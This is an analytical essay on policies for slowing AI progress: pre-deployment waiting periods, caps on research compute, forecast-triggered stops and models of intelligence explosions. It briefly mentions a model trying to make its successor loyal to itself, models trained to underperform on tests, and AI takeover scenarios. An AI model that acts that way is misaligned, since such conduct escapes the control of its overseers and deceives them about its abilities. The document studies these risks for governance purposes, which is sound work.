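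*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the rule, and that the company itself draws the line between safety work and capabilities work. The author compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent. One of his agents twice pushed code to a remote server although a rule in capital letters forbade it, and he now trusts only limits that software enforces.

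Anthropic could partly answer this objection by withholding the model from its capabilities teams for the 14 days, so that compliance would not depend on everyone remembering the rule. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could perhaps confirm this. The exemption is meant to put the strongest model to work on safety first, which is a good purpose, but it is harder to police because a tool that speeds up safety experiments will often speed up capabilities research too.

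The six-week delay to pretraining is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 prospectus that it would delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect the model against theft. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9.

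As the blog concedes, the prospectus is also fairly good evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The prospectus doesn't show how much the delay cost Anthropic.

The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move more people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to judge from the count alone how serious the issues were. Still, such fixes can justify a delay even if it barely slows the arrival of more capable models.

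### Caps on research computing

A research compute cap limits the computing power that goes into the process, not which models take part. The main proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would have a company limit the share of its computing power that goes to capabilities research and move the rest to other uses. In its example, the share for capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The company can then earn money from chips that it may no longer use for research. Zuckerberg wants companies to choose a similar allocation voluntarily, whereas a cap would make it a rule that outsiders could check.

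The AI Futures Project had earlier framed the limit as two minimums. Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their computing on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. They would also have to publish the code and results of their safety research, so a company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would be paying for work that all its competitors could use.

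Publication may also lead researchers to avoid using the company's best methods in experiments that rivals will read about, which would make the safety work less relevant to the systems that matter. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, allow some approved secrets, and raise the minimum once the arrangement works.

#### How to count it

Dean and Larsen would have companies account for their computing in four steps:

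1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip, for how long, and with what data or model.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much computing sat idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
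4. An outside auditor verifies the account.

Capabilities work includes training stronger models, running experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, and running existing models to support any of these. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.

The boundary between capabilities work and other work is still blurred. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Nobody could evade it by relabelling projects, but it would leave no room for safety research or serving customers. They prefer a narrower definition that errs towards counting too much, because missing real capabilities work does more harm than including some harmless work. They also treat activities that need little computing as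 negligible. This makes a cap easier to administer, but the cap would miss a better design that somebody works out mostly on paper, even if its effects were large.

#### How a company could evade it

A company under a cap could rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of its accounts. It could also pay another firm to generate training data with AI, or feed its own customers' conversations back into training. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do. Companies would still be tempted to label restricted projects as permitted ones. Dean and Larsen warn that this can happen without deliberate deception, as staff gradually learn to describe their projects in the permitted terms. Executives might also lie, or employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

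Dean and Larsen consider the basic accounts too weak to verify a slowdown. They think extra auditing could keep the error near 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all a company's computing, a company with a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the rule allows. That would weaken the cap considerably but not make it useless.

A waiting period needs much the same accounts. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could obey almost any restriction on research while doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An auditor can easily check the date on a model, but must also establish that the model has not been used elsewhere.

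A numerical limit gives officials less discretion than a safety case does. The AI Futures Project argues that a limit on computing applies equally to every frontier company, so a government could not easily use it to punish one it disliked. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but outsiders would be more likely to catch that than to prove that someone's judgement of risk was biased. This answers part of Le Pogam's worry about the regulator.

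A cap could also limit a company's total research computing instead of the share of its computing that goes to research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard limit on each company's total, with a progressive tax below it. A cap on the share lets a company that doubles its chips double its research computing. A limit on the total prevents that, and the tax gives companies a reason to stay well below the limit.

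### How much delay the rules would buy

The AI Futures Project has used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures. Full automation of AI research here means an AI that matches the best human researchers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog post that accompanies their proposal, adds a rough estimate for a cap.

| Measure | Main assumptions | Estimated delay |
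|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | Company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Other research and development goes on | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
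| Cap of 15% on capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | Intelligence explosion: about a year |

The estimates for the waits and the pretraining delay are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. He also calls the assumption behind the longer wait generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so its real effect would probably be smaller.

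The waits delay white-collar automation more than research automation, probably because they have more time to take effect. Each new model that could have sped up research is put to use late, and the lost time adds up. The waits also matter more as AI does more of the research, since a company that still relies mainly on people loses little by waiting for a better assistant.

The pretraining delay does so little because it holds back one training run but doesn't slow the research. While the run waits, staff can keep improving the algorithms and data with their existing models, and they may have more chips for experiments. When the run starts in January, it can use the improvements from those six weeks, which makes up for most of the lost time. The 14-day wait does affect the research, because it delays researchers' use of every new model that advances the frontier.

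A year is a much longer delay, but Larsen and Dean expect it would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to put Plan A or Plan S into effect. The estimate comes from advocates of the cap, and nobody has yet tested it on a real company.

How much a cap slows progress depends partly on what limits research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends on the computing power available for experiments. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the paper's forecasting model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If time horizons had been doubling every four months, they would then double every eight.

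But that assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone, in which AI keeps improving its own methods without more chips. If such an explosion is possible, a cap might gain less time than the model implies. It would still gain some, because the AIs doing the research need chips to run on.

A cap on the share of computing also lets the amount grow as the company's total grows. If that total tripled every year, a 15 percent share would equal what a 66 percent share provides today after about 16 months. Developers would make less progress than they would without the cap, but they would still have more computing power each year.

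Either kind of rule would shrink the United States' lead over China but probably not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

### Whether the extra time comes early or late

In the numerical example, suppose a cap halves research speed from month 0. Every date doubles. The steady version then produces a model every 12 months and reaches E at month 48. The accelerating version is more informative, because the wait and the cap slow different parts of it:

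| Model | No rule | Three-month wait | Half speed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | month 6 | month 6 | month 12 | month 12 |
| C | month 9 | month 10.5 | month 18 | month 19.5 |
| D | month 10.5 | month 13.5 | month 21 | month 24 |
| E | month 11.25 | month 15 | month 22.5 | month 27 |

Model E arrives seven and a half months later at half speed than with the wait, and all of that delay comes before model C. Under both rules, people have three months between C and D and six weeks between D and E. After E, the half-speed models arrive at ever shorter intervals as month 24 approaches, which the wait would prevent.

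The AI Futures Project sees the same weakness in its own proposal. Most of the time gained by fixing a share of computing comes while AI is still relatively weak. People would rather have that time late in an intelligence explosion, when haste is more dangerous and when more capable AI could help with alignment. In the project's modelling, a lag allows faster progress than the compute minimums at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

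Even so, elifland and romeo rate caps as equal to lags or slightly better, though they say they may change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has no effect until a new model arrives. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both. The last column of the table shows that D would then arrive four and a half months after C, and E three months after D, and both gaps are longer than under either rule alone. If politics allowed only one, they would push for whichever was clearly more feasible, since they think the choice is close.

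### A speed limit combined with a threshold

A speed limit needs a stopping rule beside it because speed limits don't depend on how a particular model behaves. If staff catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, working more slowly would probably help, but the AI Futures Project argues that the company really needs to take the model out of use until it has a good remedy.

The three-month wait also makes the rule of halting at a research speed-up of 8 more likely to work. In the accelerating version, the halt came too late to prevent D because the developer took two months to react. With the wait, C triggers the rule at month 10.5 and the halt takes effect at month 12.5, a month before D is due. In those two months the developer has only B's help and completes 8 months' worth of research instead of 20.

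With the wait, a reaction can take up to three months and still prevent D, instead of one and a half. Halving research speed has the same effect. But neither makes a late threshold safe. If the rule applied only to D, the wait would leave six weeks before E, and a two-month reaction would again be too slow.

IFP, a think tank in Washington, would instead let the threshold trigger the speed limit. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company exceeded that level, incentives would encourage it to move resources from the risky research to uses such as serving existing models and developing applications. Until then, nobody would give up the benefits of faster progress.

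That avoids slowing a harmless process, but reaction time matters again. In the accelerating version, if a cap is ordered when C arrives at month 9 and takes effect two months later, D will already have arrived and E will be only about a week away. A permanent limit is already in place when the process speeds up.

One compromise is to start with a mild limit and tighten it as AI improves. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure frontier models with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private tests, and adjust the computing minimums accordingly. Auditors would have to check that companies weren't training models to do badly on the tests on purpose. Amodei's agency could likewise lengthen the waiting period. But an agency that tightens the limit only after a measurement needs time to react, so the mild limit must be strong enough to keep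 the next model from arriving before the tighter one takes effect.

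## Stop on a forecast, before the threshold is reached

An agency that waits for a measurement acts late by the length of its reaction time. Under a forecast rule, it gives the order early enough for the stop to take effect as the threshold arrives:

order the stop when predicted time to the threshold ≤ reaction time.

If a halt takes two months to carry out, people must order it when they expect to reach the threshold in two months, or a little sooner to allow for error. This avoids overshooting the threshold if the forecast is right. But it requires accurately predicting what a future model will be able to do, while a threshold rule only requires a good test of the current model.

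### From safety buffers to forecast triggers

Early company policies already contained an implicit forecast in the safety buffer, the margin between the level at which a test triggers and the level the company considers dangerous. The first Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023, expressed this margin in effective compute, roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level. It planned to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

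If a model falls just short of the alarm at one test and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next, it is still a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 below the danger. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 1.5 lasts a little over two months. If growth became twice as fast, it would last about a month. The three-monthly tests would often give more warning than this, but any buffer measured in computing power lasts less time as progress speeds up.

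Anthropic also planned for false alarms. If a closer look showed the tests were too cautious, it could write new ones and resume training. Before each training run, it would forecast the model's abilities and the chance that it would reach the next danger level. But Anthropic called these forecasts "not hard commitments" and meant them only to inform people such as its executives and board, so a worrying forecast didn't oblige anyone to stop.

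Outsiders also found it hard to see how the buffer worked in practice. A commentator on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* could not tell how Anthropic had applied it to Claude 3. The tests for that model had a yellow line and a red line, and the commentator guessed that the gap between them was the sixfold margin.

Another developer used ordinary benchmarks as an early warning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's promise to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. The halt would last until the tests were ready. This is a sensible use of a rough predictor because the company has a clear task that it can finish during the halt.

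Proposals for governments have used forecasts more directly. Under *Taking control* (2023), regulators would halt frontier development if the risk passed an acceptable level or if "a catastrophe is imminent". The second condition requires a prediction, so someone has to decide how near and how likely the catastrophe must be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites an estimate that companies could cross danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. That forecast is a reason to build a worldwide "pause button" in advance, but the button itself would block training runs above a set amount of computing power.

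Later thresholds refer to acceleration itself. Anthropic added one for "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and in the current version it also considers whether the trend will probably lead to still faster progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues caution that automated research could speed up AI "with little warning". They work with IFP, the think tank that wants a threshold to trigger a speed limit, and they would set that threshold in advance. But they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the downsides, so for now they recommend preparations that would have few downsides if the danger never appeared.

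### A statistical test for runaway growth

People could also look for acceleration in the data. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a test for whether growth in capability feeds on itself strongly enough to run away. They start from the equation

growth rate = *a* × capability*ᵏ*,

where *a* is a constant. If *k* is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If *k* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in theory capability becomes infinite within a finite time. With the research speed-up as the measure of capability, the steady version of the numerical example has a *k* of 1 and the accelerating version a *k* of 2.

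To estimate *k*, an analyst plots the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of capability over a recent period and takes the slope. The test raises the alarm if the slope exceeds 1 by more than the likely error. Jafari and colleagues then calculate a latest date for the runaway:

time left ≤ capability^(1 − *k*) ÷ (*a*(*k* − 1)).

In the accelerating version, capability starts at 2, and *a* is set to 1/24 so that the speed-up grows from 2 to 4 in six months. The formula gives ½ × 24 = 12 months, the same limit we get by adding up the gaps between models.

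They also give a formula for how many independent measurements the test needs. Suppose the test is meant to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time and catch a real runaway 80 percent of the time. If the growth rates vary about as much as the capability scores (both on a logarithmic scale), it needs about 6.2 ÷ (*k* − 1)² measurements, which is 7 for a *k* of 2, 25 for 1.5, and 155 for 1.2.

Even seven growth rates would come too late in the accelerating version. Arrival dates alone give an analyst one growth rate per gap between models, so seven growth rates require eight models, and the eighth arrives almost at the end of month 12. A developer could instead test its unfinished models every week, but successive scores from the same model are strongly correlated, and capability changes little over a short period. Halving the range of capability measured quadruples the number of measurements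 needed.

The result also depends on where the scale starts, because adding a constant to every score changes the slope. Jafari and colleagues treat this shift as harmless, and it doesn't affect whether growth ever becomes infinite. But if an analyst subtracts 1 from the speed-up, so that no help from AI counts as 0, the slope at month 0 of the accelerating version falls from 2 to 1, and the test raises no alarm.

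A system can also become dangerous without a runaway in this sense, because steady growth can reach a dangerous level next month even if it never becomes infinite. The formula gives the latest date by which a runaway would happen, but someone planning a stop needs to know the earliest date it could happen.

The proposed controls have the same weakness. An operator could cap a data centre's power, slow its jobs, limit the data flowing in, or require an evaluation before training continues. To rule out a runaway, these controls have to keep growth slow enough that capability can't become infinite in a finite time. Any fixed doubling time meets that condition, so capability could still double every day. Jafari and colleagues leave out the detailed design of the controls and apply their theory only to stylised cases, without real data from an AI company.

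A company could reasonably use a rising slope as a reason to look more closely at its progress. But the slope would be a poor automatic trigger for stopping, and the absence of an alarm wouldn't be a good reason to carry on.

The best experimental evidence for forecasting concerns single abilities in small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked for an internal change that precedes a particular ability. In 80 training runs, the ability appeared after about 1.19 times as much training as the internal change had. If the change came at step 10,000, for example, the forecast would be about step 11,900. Across four evaluations, 39 of 40 forecast ranges contained the time when the ability appeared.

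The researchers also checked for false alarms in 33 runs built so that the forecast event would not occur. They found none, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 percent. A simpler version of the signal failed in all ten runs of one kind, so the result depends heavily on how the signal is built.

This method gives a warning when about 15 percent of the training time before the event remains. For an ability that appears three months into training, that is roughly two weeks' notice. Two months' notice would be possible only for an ability that takes more than a year of training to appear. Somebody must also know beforehand which internal change to watch for, and the researchers don't claim that the method works on frontier models.

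### How likely a disaster must be

Once a forecaster has supplied a probability, somebody still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Let *p* be the chance that going on leads to disaster, *L* the loss from the disaster, and *c* the cost of a needless stop. Going on has an average loss of *pL*. Stopping costs *c* only if there was no disaster to prevent, for an average of (1 − *p*)*c*. It is therefore better to stop when

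*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means *p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *L*).

If the disaster would be 20 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is the better choice once the forecast probability of disaster exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. If it would be 100 times as bad, that threshold drops to about 1 percent. People who agree on the forecast can still disagree about stopping because they weigh the two losses differently.

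*Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests risk thresholds no higher than 0.01 percent a year. Crossing one would trigger stricter safeguards, with the model's risk measured before those safeguards are added. Using 0.01 percent as a threshold for stopping would imply that a disaster is about 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. That isn't absurd if the disaster is human extinction, but a rule that strict would probably stop development at once and keep it stopped.

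The formula assumes that a stop always prevents the disaster. If a stop works only half the time, perhaps because a rival carries on, the threshold rises from 5 to about 9 percent. The formula also assumes that there will be no later chance to stop. If people can wait another month and still stop in time, *p* should include only the disasters that could no longer be prevented after that month.

Less burdensome measures warrant a lower threshold. Rehearsing a shutdown might be a hundredth as burdensome as a needless stop. Even if the rehearsal prevented only one disaster in ten, it would be worth doing at a *p* of about 0.5 percent. This is a good argument for the preparations that Fist and colleagues recommend, even for people who think a stop would be premature.

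### How far apart the forecasts are

The most common way to forecast AI progress is to extrapolate the trend in time horizons. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. If the threshold is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, the horizon would have to become about 14 times as long, which takes about 3.8 doublings.

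The date depends on how long each doubling takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports roughly four months.

| Doubling time | Time from 12 hours to one month | One-month horizon arrives | Order due, with a two-month reaction time |
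|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 | November 2026 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| 196 days | 25 months | March 2028 | January 2028 |

The dates in the last column span 14 months, although every row uses the same starting point and method. Fist and colleagues use a doubling time of seven months for software development, which would add another two months to the slowest date. If the starting horizon is really 6 hours instead of 12, every date falls one doubling time later. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

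The threshold is also a choice. The essay that criticised OpenAI's definition of Critical proposed halting at a horizon of two months. Reaching that horizon takes one more doubling, so the halt would come after about 14, 19 or 31 months.

Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", and that the median forecast may then be a poor guide to decisions. The rule for *p* shows why. Suppose someone in November 2026 considers the three doubling times equally likely, and thinks that reaching a one-month horizon would lead to disaster 15 percent of the time. Going by the median date of May 2027, the order could wait until March, but there is a one-in-three chance that the horizon arrives in January. The chance of a disaster that only an immediate order could prevent is therefore 5 percent, which is just enough to justify stopping in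 November. If reaching the horizon led to disaster 10 percent of the time, the figure would be 3.3 percent and waiting would be better.

A forecast rule should therefore specify which percentile of the forecast date triggers a stop. A government that waits until the median date is two months away has a roughly even chance of being too late.

### What the forecasters' record shows

Some people have forecast AI well. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote a year-by-year account of the next five years. *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as largely accurate up to April 2025, though its writer was volunteering for Kokotajlo's project and was hardly neutral. It also lists errors in Kokotajlo's account. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.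 He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not appeared.

Predicting an intelligence explosion has been harder. In April 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one begins around the middle of 2027. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by 一色, reports that by December the group's new model put the dates about four years later, with largely autonomous coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. The dates changed partly because the new model took more account of limits on electricity, data centres and chips.

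Eleven months later, the group's dates had moved much closer again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how several forecasters revised their views after METR's assessment of Anthropic. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and disagrees with the AI Futures Project about this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

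A government that followed the AI Futures Project's central dates would have planned for 2027, then for the early 2030s, and then for 2027 or soon after. These changes may be reasonable responses to new evidence. But Mowshowitz thinks many people should have revised their views months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. If forecasts change mainly when a prominent report appears, a stopping rule based on them may take effect late.

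Larger groups of experts have tended to expect slower progress. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) underestimated how quickly AI would improve on mathematics benchmarks.

Some evidence from real work points the other way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses OpenAI's data on the tasks that AI completes inside the company. At an 80 percent success rate, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The author attributes this to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messier.

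Both findings can be right, because experts may have underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise, while people who extrapolate from those scores may overestimate how much research AI can do. A forecast of real research work is closer to what a stopping rule is meant to control, but the data come from the companies and cover only four months, which is too short to establish a trend.

Because the arrival date of superintelligence is uncertain, a plan needs to allow for more than one date. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it fails either when superintelligence arrives in 2027 or when it takes longer. A stop that nobody could sustain beyond 2027 would fail in the second case.

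### Forecasts that nobody can score

People usually judge forecasters by comparing their predictions with what happened. A forecast that triggers a stop cannot be tested this way. If developers halt because somebody predicted a disaster, and no disaster follows, the stop may have prevented it or the danger may never have existed.

The missing results also distort the record, because only forecasts too low to cause a stop can be checked against an outcome. A forecaster could do well on all of those and still exaggerate whenever the estimate passed 5 percent, and nobody could show it.

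Even a perfectly honest forecaster would look bad under the rule. If every order comes at a *p* of 5 percent, about 19 stops in 20 are needless, and the chance that ten in a row are needless is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Few governments would order an eleventh stop after ten expensive ones and no disaster, even though this is the most likely record for a rule that works as intended.

Forecasters may also have a stake in the answer. A company that earns money by continuing has a reason to keep its estimate of the danger low, and people who campaign for a pause have a reason to raise theirs. Lifland and his colleagues produce some of the most widely discussed forecasts and also want AI research to pause as soon as possible. That doesn't show that they shade their numbers, and in 2025 they pushed their dates later, which weakened the case for urgency. But with a threshold near 5 percent, shading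 an estimate from 6 to 4 percent is enough to reverse the decision, and later events wouldn't reveal it.

The best available check is to score the same forecasters on questions that a stop doesn't affect, such as next quarter's test scores or how much of a project AI will complete without help. Pretraining perplexity may be another source of questions. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how its perplexity improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. If they do, forecasters could predict the next value and learn fairly soon whether they were right. A good record on perplexity would be only weak evidence that someone can predict a disaster, but scoring these predictions would identify forecasters who can't predict even the next few months.

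Better access to data would also help forecasters. Fist and colleagues point out that much of the best information on automated research stays inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the government regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If the government shared that information with independent forecasters, they could do more with some of it than with public benchmarks alone.

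After a restart, people can also check the original forecast of when the model would be finished. If someone predicted that it was two months from completion, the developer can see how much more research it needed. This doesn't test the forecast of the danger.

### The numerical example with a forecast rule

Suppose the threshold is again a research speed-up of 8, the level of model C, and the reaction time is two months. In the accelerating version, C arrives at month 9, so the order to stop must come at month 7. The stop then takes effect just as the developer finishes C, before C can do any work on D. The stop came too late to prevent D under the threshold rule.

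At month 7 the steady version still looks the same from outside. If people give the order anyway, the steady process stops at month 9, when C is half finished and due in three months.

Whether they should give the order depends on how likely they think the accelerating version is. Suppose continuing would lead to disaster half the time in the accelerating version and never in the steady one, and that a disaster is again 20 times as bad as a needless stop. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance of disaster is above 1/21, which means the chance of acceleration is above 2/21, or about 9.5 percent. So people who think there is a one-in-ten chance of acceleration should order the stop, even though it will probably prove needless.

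A shorter reaction time lets them decide later, with more of C complete:

| Reaction time | Latest order | C completed, accelerating version | C completed, steady version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | month 7 | 33% | 17% |
| 1 month | month 8 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 weeks | month 8.5 | 83% | 42% |

Someone inside the company would probably struggle to tell a project that is a third complete from one that is a sixth complete. Telling a nearly finished model from one that is less than half finished should be easier, so a shorter reaction time also makes the forecast easier.

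If the stop at month 9 turns out to be a false alarm, the length of the delay depends on how soon people find out. Suppose the developer spends a month establishing that C is only half complete, then restarts at month 10. C is now due at month 13 instead of month 12. But the developer is only three months from the threshold when it restarts, so the same rule requires another order to stop one month later.

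## How much warning there is before progress becomes too fast to stop

Most stopping rules do well in the steady version of the numerical example and badly in the accelerating version, so how well they would work in practice depends on which version is closer to the truth. CSET reports from a July 2025 workshop that some observers expect automated research to speed up AI rapidly, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Researchers have since reduced the dispute to a few quantities that companies could measure, but the estimates so far are rough.

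### Whether each improvement pays for the next

Tom Davidson, now a senior fellow at the research nonprofit Forethought, explained the standard growth model with an example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. Suppose one AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the ideas in them double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes four papers, but two researchers can write those in two months, and progress speeds up. If it took eight papers instead, they would need four months, and progress would slow down. At six papers, twice as many as the first doubling took, the pace would stay the same.

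Economists express this as a return on research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If it is below 1, each takes more time and growth gradually levels off.

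The formula applies directly to the numerical example, because each new model doubles the speed of research. The steady version has an *r* of 1. In the accelerating version ideas never get harder to find, so *r* is infinite. That is an extreme assumption, and more moderate returns give a longer warning:

| Return *r* | Each gap compared with the last | C arrives | D arrives | E arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
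| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | month 13.1 | month 21.6 | month 31.7 |
| 1 (steady version) | the same | month 12 | month 18 | month 24 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | month 10.8 | month 14.5 | month 17.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | month 10.2 | month 13.2 | month 15.4 |
| Infinite (accelerating version) | half as long | month 9 | month 10.5 | month 11.25 |

Davidson cited an Epoch AI analysis of image-recognition software, in which the second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first. That puts *r* just above 1. He warned that the data were very noisy and that results for image recognition might not carry over to more general AI.

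### Why the gaps cannot shrink to nothing

If *r* stays above 1, the gaps between models add up to a finite total, so the formula predicts infinite progress by a fixed date. With an *r* of 2, that date is about month 20. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this prediction depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, and Ord calls the time it takes to develop a better system and put it to work on the next one the generation time.

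Progress can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement happen before then, so the time each round takes has to shrink towards zero. If every round takes at least a week, no more than about 52 fit in a year, and 52 finite improvements add up to a finite total, however large each one is.

The generation time must also shrink quickly enough. The halving gaps of the accelerating version add up to only 12 months. Gaps of 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months (6 divided by the number of the round) also approach zero, but their total grows without limit. Both sequences produce models at months 6 and 9, so nobody could use the dates to tell them apart until month 10.5, when only the halving sequence produces a third model. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about how growth works, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one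 out.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time each round of self-improvement takes can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such changes probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI takes over the research, settle at a much faster but constant growth rate once rounds can get no shorter, and level off when improvements run out.

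This makes infinite progress less likely, but it doesn't make fast progress safe. Suppose each model in the accelerating version takes at least a month. The gaps are then 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and one month for every later model. If each model still doubles the speed-up, research becomes about 4,000 times as fast over the following year. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

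### What slows the research down

Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest objection to a large speed-up, though not a decisive one. AI researchers with plenty of ideas would still have to wait for results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs.

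If experiments take half of a project's time and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project runs only 1.8 times as fast. But AI could reduce the time spent on experiments by finding bugs beforehand, ending runs as soon as the answer is clear, and learning more from each result. If this halved the experiment time, the project would run 3.3 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far research labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

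Training time slows progress less, because a company can trade some efficiency for speed. Davidson gives the example of a company whose AI has made training 10,000 times as efficient. If the company trains for one month instead of three, it gives up a factor of 3 but still gains a factor of more than 3,000. Many improvements also don't require a new model. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, often takes less than 1 percent of the computing used for the original training.

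Research is also hard to divide among many workers. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of AI copies. But copies may duplicate each other's work, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. If progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, 10,000 times as many researchers would produce only 100 times the progress.

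In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* modelled these limits and found that they could slow or prevent an explosion after full automation. If algorithms have improved fairly slowly in the past, the model produces no explosion with a fixed stock of chips and other inputs. If they have improved faster, the result also depends on how well AI can find ways to divide the research into parallel tasks. Epoch AI notes that AI could also speed up research in other ways, such as making each copy more intelligent.

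Hardware can limit software progress because some better methods help only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress has been greatest at large scale. If that continues, automated researchers could discover better algorithms and then have to wait for enough chips to benefit from them. But researchers may have found such methods because they expected ever larger computers. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different methods.

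AI may also help expand the supply of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers feedback through chip technology and chip production as well as through software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a loop in which AI workers earn money that pays for more chips, which run more AI workers. According to the article, the evidence for this loop is stronger than for the algorithmic one. People would probably get more warning of the chip loop, because factories and power stations take years to build and are hard to hide.

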